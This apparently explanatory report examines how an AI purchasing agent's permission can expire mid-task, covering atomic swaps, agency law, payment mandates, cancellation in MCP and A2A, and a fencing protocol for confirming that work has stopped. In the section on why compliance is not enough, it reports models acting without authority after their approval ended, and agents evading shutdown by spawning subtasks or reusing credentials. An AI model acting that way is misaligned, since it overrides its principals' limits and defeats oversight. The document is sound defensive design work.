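The purchasing agent loses its permission to undo things at expiry, whereas expiry in a *hashed timelock contract* returns everyone's property. These contracts are small programs that hold digital money on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Two people can use them to swap money held on two different blockchains without trusting each other or a bank.

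Suppose Alice and Bob want to swap coins. Alice picks a secret number and computes its *hash*, a fingerprint that anyone can check against the secret but that nobody can feasibly turn back into it. The swap then goes like this:

1. Alice locks her coins in a contract that pays Bob if he supplies the secret by 18:00. After that, she can take them back.
2. Bob sees this and locks his coins under the same fingerprint. His contract pays Alice if she supplies the secret by 17:00, after which he can take his coins back.
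3. Alice supplies the secret and collects Bob's coins, which makes the secret public.
4. Bob reads the secret and uses it to collect Alice's coins.

If Alice never supplies the secret, Bob recovers his coins after 17:00 and Alice recovers hers after 18:00. Neither needs the other's consent. The hour between the deadlines protects Bob. If both contracts ended at 17:00, Alice could collect at 16:59:59 and leave him no time to use the secret.

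Maurice Herlihy (2018) extends this to longer chains in *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps*. In his example, Alice wants to buy Carol's car but has the wrong kind of coins, so Bob exchanges them. The three contracts expire 6Δ, 5Δ and 4Δ after the start, where Δ is the longest it takes for one person's step to appear on a ledger and for the next person to notice it. This gives each person time to pass the secret along before the next deadline. Herlihy proves that nobody who follows the protocol gives something up without getting what they were promised.

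That guarantee depends on everyone being able to act in time. Suppose Bob is an agent whose grant ends at 17:00, and Alice collects his coins at 16:59. After 17:00, Bob knows the secret but has no permission to use it. At 18:00, Alice takes her own coins back and has both his and hers. Bob's grant should last at least until 18:00, or include a narrow permission to collect the coins after 17:00.

### The free option in a deadline

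Once Bob has locked his coins, he can't withdraw, but Alice can wait until just before 17:00 to decide whether to go ahead. Suppose each side's coins are worth $6,000 at first, Alice's keep their value, and Bob's are equally likely to be worth $6,300 or $5,700 by the deadline. Alice completes the swap only if Bob's coins have gone up. She gains $300 half the time and loses nothing otherwise, so the choice is worth $150 to her on average and costs Bob the same amount.

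*On the Optionality and Fairness of Atomic Swaps* (Han, Lin and Yu, 2019) treats Alice's position as an American call option, a right to buy at a fixed price at any time up to a set date. Investors normally pay a premium for such a right, but Alice gets it for free. Bob has a choice too. After Alice locks her coins, he can look at the prices and decide not to lock his, which leaves hers stuck until 18:00.

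*Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions* (Xue and Herlihy, 2021) calls walking away like this a "sore loser" attack. It has the parties put up premiums that compensate anyone whose property is left locked. This can't remove the risk completely, but the paper shows how to make it as small as the parties like. But the contract can't distinguish a sore loser from someone whose connection failed, so both pay the premium.

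The hall's hold, which runs until 18:00, gives the firm an option of the same kind. The agent can't confirm after 17:00, so the last hour is useful to the firm only if a person might still pay or renew the grant. If there is a 2% chance per hour that another customer would want the hall, that hour costs the hall $120 on average. If nobody at the firm plans to do either, the firm should release the hold at 17:00.

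### What a counterparty can ask for

The printer could ask for the grant's end time with each order. At 16:50 it would have learned that it had ten minutes to settle any questions with the agent. Knowing the end time doesn't protect the printer against earlier revocation, which could come at 16:55, and it may make the printer wary of all late orders from agents. After Herstatt failed, according to Coombs, traders dealt only with the counterparties they trusted most, and small and medium-sized banks had trouble for longer than the rest.

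The printer could also refuse to start until someone whose authority outlasts the grant had confirmed the order. It would buy no board before then, so it could lose only the profit on the job. The firm would lose a few minutes of production, which matters little unless the displays are urgent.

A deposit suits urgent work. If the printer already holds $1,200 when the firm disowns the order at 18:50, it is $800 short instead of $2,000. The firm then bears a risk like that of Herstatt's trading partners, because the printer might close before it delivers anything. For larger sums, a third party can hold the money. When the Drexel Burnham Lambert group collapsed in 1990, its London trading company and the banks it dealt with were each afraid to pay first. The Bank of England collected the banks' payments, told the company it had them, and released them after the company paid its side.

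The printer also needs a contact it can call after 17:00:00 who has the authority to confirm or cancel. If it reaches that person at 17:05 and the firm cancels, the printer will have spent $1,125, which the charge covers. If nobody answers, it can stop work at 17:14, when its spending reaches $1,200. A $1,200 deposit would cover that spending even if the firm never called.

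## Who bears the loss in law

If the firm and the printer can't agree on who pays, a court has to decide. The nearest rules come from agency law, which was developed for people who act on behalf of another person or firm, called the *principal*.

### Actual and apparent authority

An agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal has told it to do, directly or by implication. US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. A human buyer who may order displays could therefore argue that she may also cancel them, but not after the firm's deadline for her to stop acting altogether.

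Under section 3.03, in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent has *apparent authority* when a third party reasonably believes the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. Suppose a firm introduces its buyer to a printing company and later dismisses her. If the printing company hasn't heard about the dismissal, her next order can still bind the firm. Her own assurance that she still works there wouldn't be enough, because the belief has to come from the firm.

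Under Section 3.11, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. Trans-Lex's *Principle II.4*, part of a collection of principles for international trade, contains a similar rule but also requires the third party to act in good faith.

### The printer's claim

If a court treated the purchasing agent like a human one, the order for the displays would bind the firm, because the agent had actual authority when it placed the order at 16:50. The later expiry wouldn't undo the order. If the firm cancelled, it would owe the $1,200 whether or not the printer ever saw the grant.

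The time limit matters for anything the agent does later. Suppose its token works until 17:30, and at 17:10 it orders a second set of displays on the same terms.

| The agent's act | The firm had told the printer about the 17:00 limit | The firm had not told the printer |
|---|---|---|
| First order, 16:50 | Binds the firm | Binds the firm |
| Second order, 17:10 | Probably doesn't bind the firm | Probably binds the firm |
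| Cancelling the first order, 17:10 | The printer should check with the firm | The printer can probably stop work and charge $1,200 |

A printer that knew the limit and bought $1,000 worth of board for the second order would probably have to bear that cost. It could argue that the grant must have been renewed because the token still worked. That argument would be weak if the printer's own records included the end time, but stronger if the firm had often extended grants without telling anybody.

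A printer that didn't know about the limit has a strong claim against the firm, because the firm had let the agent order from it 20 minutes earlier and had issued a token that still worked.

Stating an end time can also bind the firm. If the firm tells the printer that the agent may order until 17:00, then revokes the permission at 16:55 without telling the printer, an order placed at 16:57 probably still binds the firm, because the printer would be relying on the firm's statement.

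These answers apply general rules to an invented case and don't come from a court judgment. The least certain points are whether an end time in a data field counts as notice if no employee read it, and whether a working token counts as a statement by the firm.

### When the agent is software

In most legal systems, a program can't be a legal agent because it isn't a person. UNCITRAL's *Guide to Enactment*, a commentary by the UN body for international trade law, describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. A court could apply agency rules by analogy, or it could treat the program's order as the firm's own act, which lawyers call *attribution*.

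The two approaches can lead to different results. If agency law applies by analogy, a printer that knew the limit couldn't rely on the 17:10 order. If the law simply treats the AI agent as the firm's tool, the order counts as the firm's own, and the firm needs some other reason to escape it, such as the law of mistake.

The main US statute, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, leaves this choice open. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's note, reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Under section 14, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. The firm using the agent therefore can't escape the second order just because no employee saw it. But the section doesn't address expired permission,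 and it leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law.

Section 15 of the uniform text helps establish notice. A message counts as received once it enters, in usable form, a system that the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody has looked at it. The printer therefore couldn't deny receiving an end time that arrived with the first order. But the Act leaves the legal effect of receipt to other law, so a court would still have to decide whether the printer should have acted on the end time.

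The UNCITRAL (2024) Model Law on Automated Contracting is more specific, but it is a template that takes effect only where a state enacts it. Article 7 attributes a system's action according to the procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result does not by itself change this. The *Guide* adds that attribution is usually the first step towards determining liability but doesn't settle it.

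States can also adopt an optional article 8, which stops the printer from relying on an action if two conditions hold:

- the firm could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the printer knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the firm didn't expect it.

If the firm had told the printer about the limit, the second condition would probably hold for the 17:10 order. The first is harder to meet, because a firm that left a token working for half an hour after the grant ended might reasonably have expected a person or a program to use it. The firm could then be liable even though the printer knew the limit, which is worse for the firm than the result under agency law. If the printer didn't know and had no reason to know, the second condition fails and article 8 doesn't help the firm.

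The firm can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on a procedure under article 7. For example, its contract with the printer could state that an order counts as the firm's only if it reaches the printer's server before the stated end time. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard clauses, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them.

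### Laws that let begun business finish

Lawmakers have sometimes allowed a payment to go ahead after the authority behind it has ended. In the US, section 4-405 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers a bank whose customer dies. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4-405*, the customer's death doesn't end the bank's authority to pay until the bank knows of it and has had a reasonable opportunity to act.

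Even a bank that knows a customer has died may, for ten days after the death, pay cheques she wrote on or before the day she died, unless someone claiming an interest in the account orders it to stop. A plumber who got a cheque the day before she died can therefore still cash it the following week.

The European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998), known as the Settlement Finality Directive, protects certain transfer orders when a member of a payment system becomes insolvent. An order that entered the system before the insolvency proceedings opened stays binding. An order that entered afterwards is binding only if the system carried it out the same business day and the system's operator can prove that it neither knew nor should have known of the proceedings when the order became irrevocable. Each system's rules define when an order enters it.

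Neither law covers permission granted to an AI agent, but they offer four models for dealing with the hall payment, which the agent sent at 16:59:58 and the hall's bank accepted at 17:00:03.

| Model | What it turns on | Result for the hall payment |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4-405, general rule | Knowledge, and time to act on it | Goes ahead unless the bank knew the grant had ended and could have stopped the payment |
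| Section 4-405, ten-day rule | The date of the instruction and a fixed number of days | Goes ahead, unless someone entitled to do so stops it |
| Directive, order entered in time | Time of entry | Goes ahead if sending counts as entry |
| Directive, order entered late | The operator's ignorance and the end of the business day | If acceptance counts as entry, goes ahead only if the operator can prove it had no reason to know |

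Knowledge is a poor test for an expiry because a bank that received the end time with the grant at 16:40 already knows when the permission will end, whereas it has to be told of a death. The ten-day rule suits the hall payment better because it depends on when the customer gave the instruction and lets her side stop the payment. The firm would want a much shorter period, perhaps the nine seconds it might allow for finishing a step.

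Time of entry also works well if everyone defines it the same way, but often they don't. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would replace the directive, the European Commission says that member states define the moment of finality differently, which especially harms payments that cross several systems. A firm and a hall could likewise disagree over a difference of five seconds.

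The directive also doesn't cover a payment instruction that an ordinary account holder gives its bank. Linklaters' *Ordinary account holders not within scope of Settlement Finality protections* (2019) reports that the EU's Court of Justice held this in the case of a Latvian company, which couldn't use the directive to enforce an instruction it had given its Lithuanian bank shortly before the bank entered insolvency. The firm's instruction to its own bank would fall outside the directive for the same reason.

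A binding payment doesn't determine who finally bears the loss, either. The preamble to the European Union's directive allows claims over the underlying deal, for instance after fraud or a technical error, as long as they don't reverse the transfer inside the system. A $6,000 payment to the hall could be final on Friday, and the hall could still have to repay the money after a lawsuit.

### Mandates in agent payments

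It is easier to prove whether the printer knew the limit if the limit is sent with the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with *mandates*, signed digital records of what a user allows an agent to buy and pay for. The seller receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the money receive a payment mandate.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present for the purchase signs *open* mandates in advance, with limits such as a budget or a list of sellers. Once the agent finds something to buy, it signs *closed* mandates for that exact purchase. The seller checks the closed checkout mandate against the open one before completing the sale.

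A mandate can state its expiry in the `exp` field, in seconds since the start of 1970. The protocol recommends giving an open mandate the shortest life that will let the agent finish its task, and one example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lasts 3,600 seconds. For the launch event, the firm would enter the value for 17:00:00 that day. The schemas for closed mandates make the field optional, so a printer that wants to know the end time should insist on it. A payment mandate can also set a later payment date, and the firm should check that this date isn't after the grant ends.

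After accepting or rejecting the checkout, the seller returns a signed receipt with the time, the result and a fingerprint of the closed mandate. The payment processor issues a similar receipt for the payment. In a dispute, anyone with all four records can recompute the fingerprints and confirm that the records belong to the same purchase.

A receipt from 16:50 would support the printer's claim that it accepted the first order in time. A receipt from 17:10 would help the firm, because it would show that the printer accepted the second order after the mandate ended at 17:00, with that limit in its own files. The printer supplies the time on the checkout receipt, so the firm might dispute the printer's clock if an order was accepted within a second or two of the deadline.

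AP2 also prohibits an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. If the agent had paid the hall through AP2 and heard nothing by 17:00:00, it wouldn't have been allowed to use a second open mandate to pay again.

But dispute resolution is outside AP2's scope, as are how long companies must keep the records and how others can retrieve them. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, points out that AP2 therefore has no rule for who bears the loss. In his example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, yet nothing in them links the charge to the user's instruction. Luitel proposes a short-lived reference number for each task, which every company involved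 would store with its own record.

He reports that lawmakers and standards bodies have only begun to deal with this. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, but would not expressly require evidence that connects the records of different companies. The US standards institute NIST published a draft paper on agent identity in February 2026, but its proposed first effort covers only agents working inside an organisation. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, and the firm's purchasing agent comes from outside the printer's organisation.

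### Principal or counterparty

The first argument for making the firm pay is that it chose the agent, set the deadline and controlled how long the token would work. It could have made the token expire at 17:00:00 at almost no expense, which the printer had no way of doing. UNCITRAL's *Guide* also starts from the principle that a business using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system produces. If printers had to pay for losses caused by limits they never saw, they would need to call each customer before cutting a board, and honest customers would pay for those calls through higher prices.

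By contrast, a printer that has received the limit can have its software check whether the limit has passed before starting the job, while the firm may not discover the second order until the next morning. If the firm had to pay regardless, a printer short of work would have good reason to accept late orders, and an end time would protect the firm only against its most scrupulous suppliers. The principal may also be a private person dealing with a retailer far better equipped to run the check.

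If the loss depends on notice, a printer might prefer not to know when an agent's permission ends. It could leave the end time off its order form and then claim that nobody had told it. Article 8 partly deals with this problem by counting what the other party could reasonably be expected to have known. A court might say that a printer selling to agents should expect their permission to have limits and ask about them, but that would make every agent's customer history and token weaker evidence of authority.

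The agent's supplier may be at fault too, for example if a bug made the agent ignore the deadline. The model law doesn't affect any claim the firm has against the supplier. The printer shouldn't have to wait for that dispute to end, since it had no part in choosing the software. The firm can pay the printer first and then, if its contract with the supplier allows it, seek the money from the supplier.

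On balance, the firm should pay for any order the printer accepted before 17:00, and for later orders if it didn't tell the printer when the agent's permission ended. If the printer had received the end time, it should bear the cost of new work it accepts after that. Cancellations should be an exception, because a printer that ignores one sent at 17:10 keeps adding to the bill. The firm can name its clean-up service in the original order so that the printer knows whose cancellation it can safely accept after 17:00.

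## Testing the design and confirming that the work has stopped

By 17:30, the firm may know who pays for the displays but not whether the agent has started anything else. The agent's process has exited, the hall has accepted a request to cancel, and the token no longer works, but the hall could still take the $6,000 at 17:40.

### Why work can continue without the agent

| What the firm sees | What it shows | What can still happen |
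|---|---|---|
| The agent's process has exited | One program on one machine has stopped | A mailing service sends the invitations at a time the agent set earlier |
| The hall has accepted a request to cancel | The hall received the request | The payment job finishes before the hall stops it |
| The token no longer works | The issuer rejects that token | A delivery company uses a separate credential the agent gave it, or the hall completes a payment it had already prepared |

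Zhu and Wang call anything that can preserve, pass on or use authority a *carrier*. Examples are queued jobs, timers, delegated credentials, reservations and retry records, and many of these are on other companies' machines. Seeing all three signs together doesn't do much more to confirm that the work has stopped, because all three can appear while the same job is still queued.

### What MCP and A2A promise about cancellation

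The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. Both let a client cancel work, but neither guarantees that the work stops.

Under the July 2026 specification from Model Context Protocol (2026), a program that gets no answer to an ordinary request within its time limit should cancel the request and stop waiting. Over the web, it cancels by closing the connection. With a ten-second limit, the agent's software would cancel the hall payment request at 17:00:08, by which time the hall might already have the money.

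The Model Context Protocol software kit for the Ruby programming language doesn't force a running tool to stop when a request is cancelled. The tool has to detect the cancellation and stop itself. If it finishes after the server has registered the cancellation, the server withholds the reply. An agent that cancels a payment can therefore lose the receipt even though the payment succeeded.

Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026) explains that the July revision handles long-running work through an extension. The server returns a task number, which the client uses to check the status. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires a server to acknowledge a request to cancel but not to stop the work, and the task may never reach the status "cancelled". The client is allowed to delete its own records of the task as soon as it has sent the request. The firm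 should keep them, because the task number may be its only way to find out what happened to the $6,000.

The other statuses can mislead too. A task can be marked "completed" even though its tool call returned an error. A server may also mark a task "failed" because its retention period has ended, and then delete it. The firm can't tell from either status alone whether the hall has the money.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says that the server will try to cancel a task when asked, but that success isn't guaranteed. A client can safely repeat the request, although the server may answer "not found" if it has already cancelled and deleted the task. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its A2A cancel command, tells developers to expect no more updates where the command is supported. A firm could easily mistake the lack of updates for proof that nothing more will happen.

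These rules are reasonable because a server may be unable to stop a payment that its bank has already accepted. But an acknowledgement doesn't show that the work has stopped, so the firm needs evidence from the service that carries out the action.

### Ending the grant and fencing each service

Zhu and Wang's protocol collects that evidence. Its goal is *authorization quiescence*, which means that no new effect can begin under one particular ended grant. For the launch event, it would work like this:

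1. The firm's ledger, a durable record of its grants, marks the grant as ended. In the same step, it fixes a list of the services the agent's work could reach and a list of the messages that still need a final answer. From then on, nobody can issue or delegate authority under that grant.
2. Each service places a *fence*, a barrier that refuses every later request made under the ended grant.
3. Each service goes through the work it already holds and closes it, or issues a signed receipt for anything it accepted before the fence.
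4. A verifier compares the services' signed reports and gives a verdict.

The ledger entry can't stop a payment that is already on its way. Suppose the grant ends at 17:00:00 and the hall places its fence at 17:00:05. A payment the hall accepts at 17:00:03 goes through, and its receipt shows that it came before the fence. The hall refuses a payment that arrives at 17:00:06. It can use its own log to tell whether each payment came before or after the fence, so its clock doesn't have to match the firm's.

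However, this lets a payment through three seconds after the deadline. The protocol accounts for such payments but doesn't prevent them. A firm that wants a strict limit should give the hall the end time in advance and have the hall check it too. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only if the time comes from an authenticated source and the parties have set limits on clock differences and delays.

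A fence can also block the clean-up. If the clean-up service tries to cancel the displays under the ended grant, the printer's fence will reject the request. The firm should therefore authorize the clean-up under a separate grant with its own identifier, and the fence should still respond to status queries. Zhu and Wang also treat compensation as work that needs its own authorization.

### Accounting for messages in transit

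Suppose the hall forwards the payment request to its bank at 16:59:59, and the network delays it. The bank finds its queue empty at 17:00:04, the hall finds its own queue empty at 17:00:05, and the request reaches the bank at 17:00:06. Both companies reported accurately, but the request was in neither queue because it was still in transit.

Zhu and Wang therefore give every message between services a unique identifier and require three lists to match:

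messages sent = messages on the ledger's fixed list = messages with a final answer.

A message has a final answer when a listed service has accepted it, a fence has refused it, or it has expired under an enforced deadline. A service that accepts a message must also account for the work that message creates. Messages have to be checked individually because errors can cancel out in the totals. If message 4 had no final answer and the bank had counted message 7 twice, the totals would still agree.

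### Three possible verdicts

The verifier returns *quiescent*, *not quiescent* or *indeterminate*. At 17:30, the firm might get these results:

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Every service has a fence, and all work and messages are accounted for | Quiescent |
| A mailing service still has the invitations queued under the ended grant | Not quiescent |
| The hall hasn't reported | Indeterminate |
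| The invitations are queued, and the hall hasn't reported | Not quiescent |

Fixing a known problem takes priority over filling a gap in the evidence. In the last case, the firm can have the mailing service delete the queue without waiting for the hall.

Missing evidence never counts as success, because a hall that has finished looks the same as one that is about to take the payment if neither answers. Zhu and Wang don't change a status from "indeterminate" to "quiescent" because of a timeout, a run of failed retries, a majority vote or the agent's own assurance.

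However, the firm may never be able to confirm that the work has stopped. If the hall closes for good and its server never answers, the result stays indeterminate, and the firm can't keep $6,000 reserved forever. At some point a manager may reasonably close the account the hall could draw on, or accept the risk. The firm should record either choice as a decision about risk, not as evidence that the work stopped.

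The firm may also have unfinished orders and unpaid bills after a quiescent verdict, and it has to track these separately. The printer accepted its order at 16:50 and could still be cutting boards at 19:30, even though the verdict treats that order as accounted for. The hall's fence can stop the agent from confirming the hold, but the room may stay unavailable to other customers until 18:00.

### Work with independent permission

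Stopping everything the agent touched could interrupt legitimate work. Suppose the marketing department has its own grant, valid until Friday, that also allows the mailing service to send the invitations. The service needn't stop sending them just because the purchasing agent's grant has ended.

Zhu and Wang record every smallest set of grants that would be enough for a piece of work, and which set the work is actually using. If A is the purchasing grant and B is marketing's, there are two possibilities:

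- {A}, {B}: either grant is enough, so the work may switch to B when A ends.
- {A, B}: the work needs both, so it has to stop when A ends.

To switch to B, the software has to check that B is still valid, authorize the same operation again and record the change in one atomic step. It can't add guests or change the message during the switch. Without these checks, an agent could keep its old work going by relabelling it as marketing's.

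For the invitations, somebody also has to decide whether they should go out. Marketing's permission doesn't guarantee that the firm has a hall.

### Seventeen test cases

Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation with 17 cases. In the main comparison, a worker program scheduled an effect, acknowledged a later request to cancel, and then tried to carry out the effect anyway.

| What the test did | Runs | What happened to the late effect |
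|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled the work and ended the grant in the ledger | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the work, ended the grant and placed a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Ended the grant, placed a fence and reloaded the ledger | 1 | Refused |
| Ended the grant and placed a fence while an older process was still running | 1 | Refused |

The software reloads the ledger before each decision, so it refused the older process even though that process had opened the ledger while the grant was still valid.

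The other ten cases included missing evidence, messages in transit and switching to another grant. The result was indeterminate in both cases with missing evidence. All 17 cases gave the expected result, and a separately written checker reached the same result in each. The checker also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to look internally consistent.

The comparison shows why the fence matters, because the worker did the same thing in the first three rows. But the test used no outside service, and its "effects" were inert records that a local program accepted or refused. One or two runs are enough to demonstrate the mechanism in that program. They don't show how often late effects occur in practice, or whether a real hall could maintain a fence.

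### When a service doesn't cooperate

Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never returns a false "quiescent", but only under nine assumptions. Two more are needed to show that it eventually reaches a positive verdict. For the launch event, the main assumptions are that:

- the firm's list includes every service and route through which the agent's authority could cause an effect
- each service can account for all its outstanding work and messages
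- each service checks its fence at the commitment point and keeps the fence after a crash
- the services report truthfully, and nobody can forge their reports.

All of this depends on the hall's cooperation. If the hall offers no reliable status query, fence, enforced expiry or final receipt, the verifier can't return "quiescent" for the event as a whole. A small venue with an ordinary booking page might offer none of these.

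The firm can reduce the number of requests it has to check by sending all the agent's requests through its own gateway, which holds the credentials and has a fence. After 17:00:00, the gateway would release nothing more under the ended grant, so the firm would need to check only the requests that had already left, here the hall payment, the print order and the hold. A person could do that with two phone calls.

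A gateway works only if the agent can't get around it. If the agent also has a company card number or a browser logged in to the hall's website, the gateway won't stop it from paying.

### Why the agent's compliance isn't enough

The firm may not be able to rely on telling the agent to stop and asking it to confirm that it has. In Santos-Grueiro's 2026 tests, three of the five models went ahead without authority at least once even after a notice that their approval no longer held.

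The software that runs the model can also fail to stop. Zhu and Wang cite *Stop Means Stop*, a study of agent frameworks that found work continuing after cancellation, calls running past their time limits, and steps running again. A model that stops when told to can't prevent this if its framework has left a job running in the background.

Zhu and Wang assume that the agent may work against the shutdown by starting new subtasks just before the grant ends, reusing old credentials or passing its work off as someone else's. A purchasing agent may never do any of this deliberately, but a fence that withstands these attempts also stops a model that has misread the time or a retry program that someone forgot to turn off.

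### A test plan for the launch event

The firm can build imitation versions of the hall, the printer and the mailing service, each with its own records. A relay between them and the agent's software can delay, drop or repeat messages. The tests should use a simulated clock and, at first, a fixed script in place of the language model, so that the firm can reproduce any failure.

| What varies | Settings | Number |
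|---|---|---|
| Step at which the grant ends | Hold, displays, payment, invitations | 4 |
| Moment | Before the request leaves, while the service handles it, after the service has acted | 3 |
| Messages | All arrive, the request gets lost, the reply gets lost, the request arrives 20 minutes late | 4 |
| Compensating action | Works, fails | 2 |
| Service's clock | Correct, one second fast, one second slow | 3 |

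This gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 288 combinations. Running each once with an expiry and once with a sudden revocation makes 576 runs. Some combinations are redundant, since a request that is never sent can't lose its reply, but running them all is easier than filtering out the redundant ones. For the invitations, the test has to move the deadline to about 17:05 so that the grant ends during the mailing.

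The firm should write down the acceptable results before it starts. For example:

| The grant ends | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| Before the agent requests the hold | Nothing has changed outside the firm |
| After the hold, before the print order | The firm releases the hold or lets it lapse, at no cost |
| While the printer is handling the order | The printer refuses the order, or accepts it once and the clean-up service cancels it |
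| After the print order, before the payment | The clean-up service cancels the displays for $1,200 and releases the hold |
| While the hall is handling the payment | The hall takes $6,000 once or not at all, and the firm keeps the amount reserved until it knows |
| After the payment, with the reply lost | The clean-up service finds the payment and calls a person |
| After 120 of the 200 invitations | The other 80 go out if the grant allows it, or a person decides, and the hall stays booked meanwhile |

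If cancelling the displays fails, the result is acceptable if a named person learns of it while the printer can still stop. A log entry that nobody reads until Monday should count as a failure.

After each run, the firm should count five things:

| Count | What to include | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Two payments, orders or invitations for the same purpose | 0 |
| Orphaned holds | Holds that nobody may still confirm, and the minutes each one blocks the room | 0 after clean-up |
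| Late effects | Anything a service accepts under the ended grant after its fence | 0 |
| Unpaid counterparties | Anyone owed money with no payment or named person dealing with it, and the amount owed | 0 |
| False all-clears | Verdicts of "quiescent" followed by a late effect | 0 |

The firm should separately record effects that occur between the end of the grant and the fence, because they show how much later the real deadline is than the intended one. It should take all these counts from the imitation services' records, because the agent's log can't show a payment if confirmation never reached the agent.

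Each run has to continue until every timer has gone off. A test that ended at 17:00:16 would miss invitations scheduled for 17:05 and a payment that arrived 20 minutes late. With a simulated clock, the firm can move ahead to the next morning in a few seconds.

The firm should design some runs to fail. If it removes the hall's fence and grant check, the delayed payment should go through. If the payment doesn't go through, the test isn't producing the late effect that the fence is meant to stop. If the firm deletes the hall's report, the verdict should change to indeterminate. The firm should also restart the ledger and the clean-up service partway through to check that both still treat the grant as ended.

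An agent that never bought anything would score zero on all five counts, so the firm should also run the task with plenty of time and check that the firm gets its event. The test should also include some work under another department's grant and count how often the shutdown wrongly stops that work.

Once the scripted tests pass, the firm can repeat the most important cases with the real model. The model's choices vary between runs, so one clean run is weak evidence that the design works. If a case runs *n* times without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, or about 3% after 100 clean runs.

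Imitation services behave only as their programmers expect the real ones to. Before relying on the results, the firm should ask the real hall and printer how they handle a request that arrives after the end time, and send one using a test account or a small order it can afford to lose.

### The gap in published evidence

The firm has little published data to compare its results with. *Always-On Agents* found that researchers have focused more on how agents accumulate and retrieve stored state, such as memories and permissions, than on how to govern it, recover it or give it up. The survey describes its coverage of the field as incomplete, so it may have missed relevant tests.

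AOEP-v0, a pilot evaluation also proposed in the survey, scores how an agent's stored records change and whether it can recover from errors, rather than only the quality of its answers. This is closer to what the firm needs, but the pilot mainly shows which information about permission and recovery current memory software does not expose.

Zhu and Wang tested the refusal of late effects but not refunds or cancellations. Heisterberg and colleagues tested cancellations after a program had been killed, but the services in their tests accepted every cancellation. Neither team tested a payment that is still in transit when the permission needed to refund it expires. The firm could publish its own counts for that case without revealing anything about its suppliers, because the hall and the printer in its tests are imitations.
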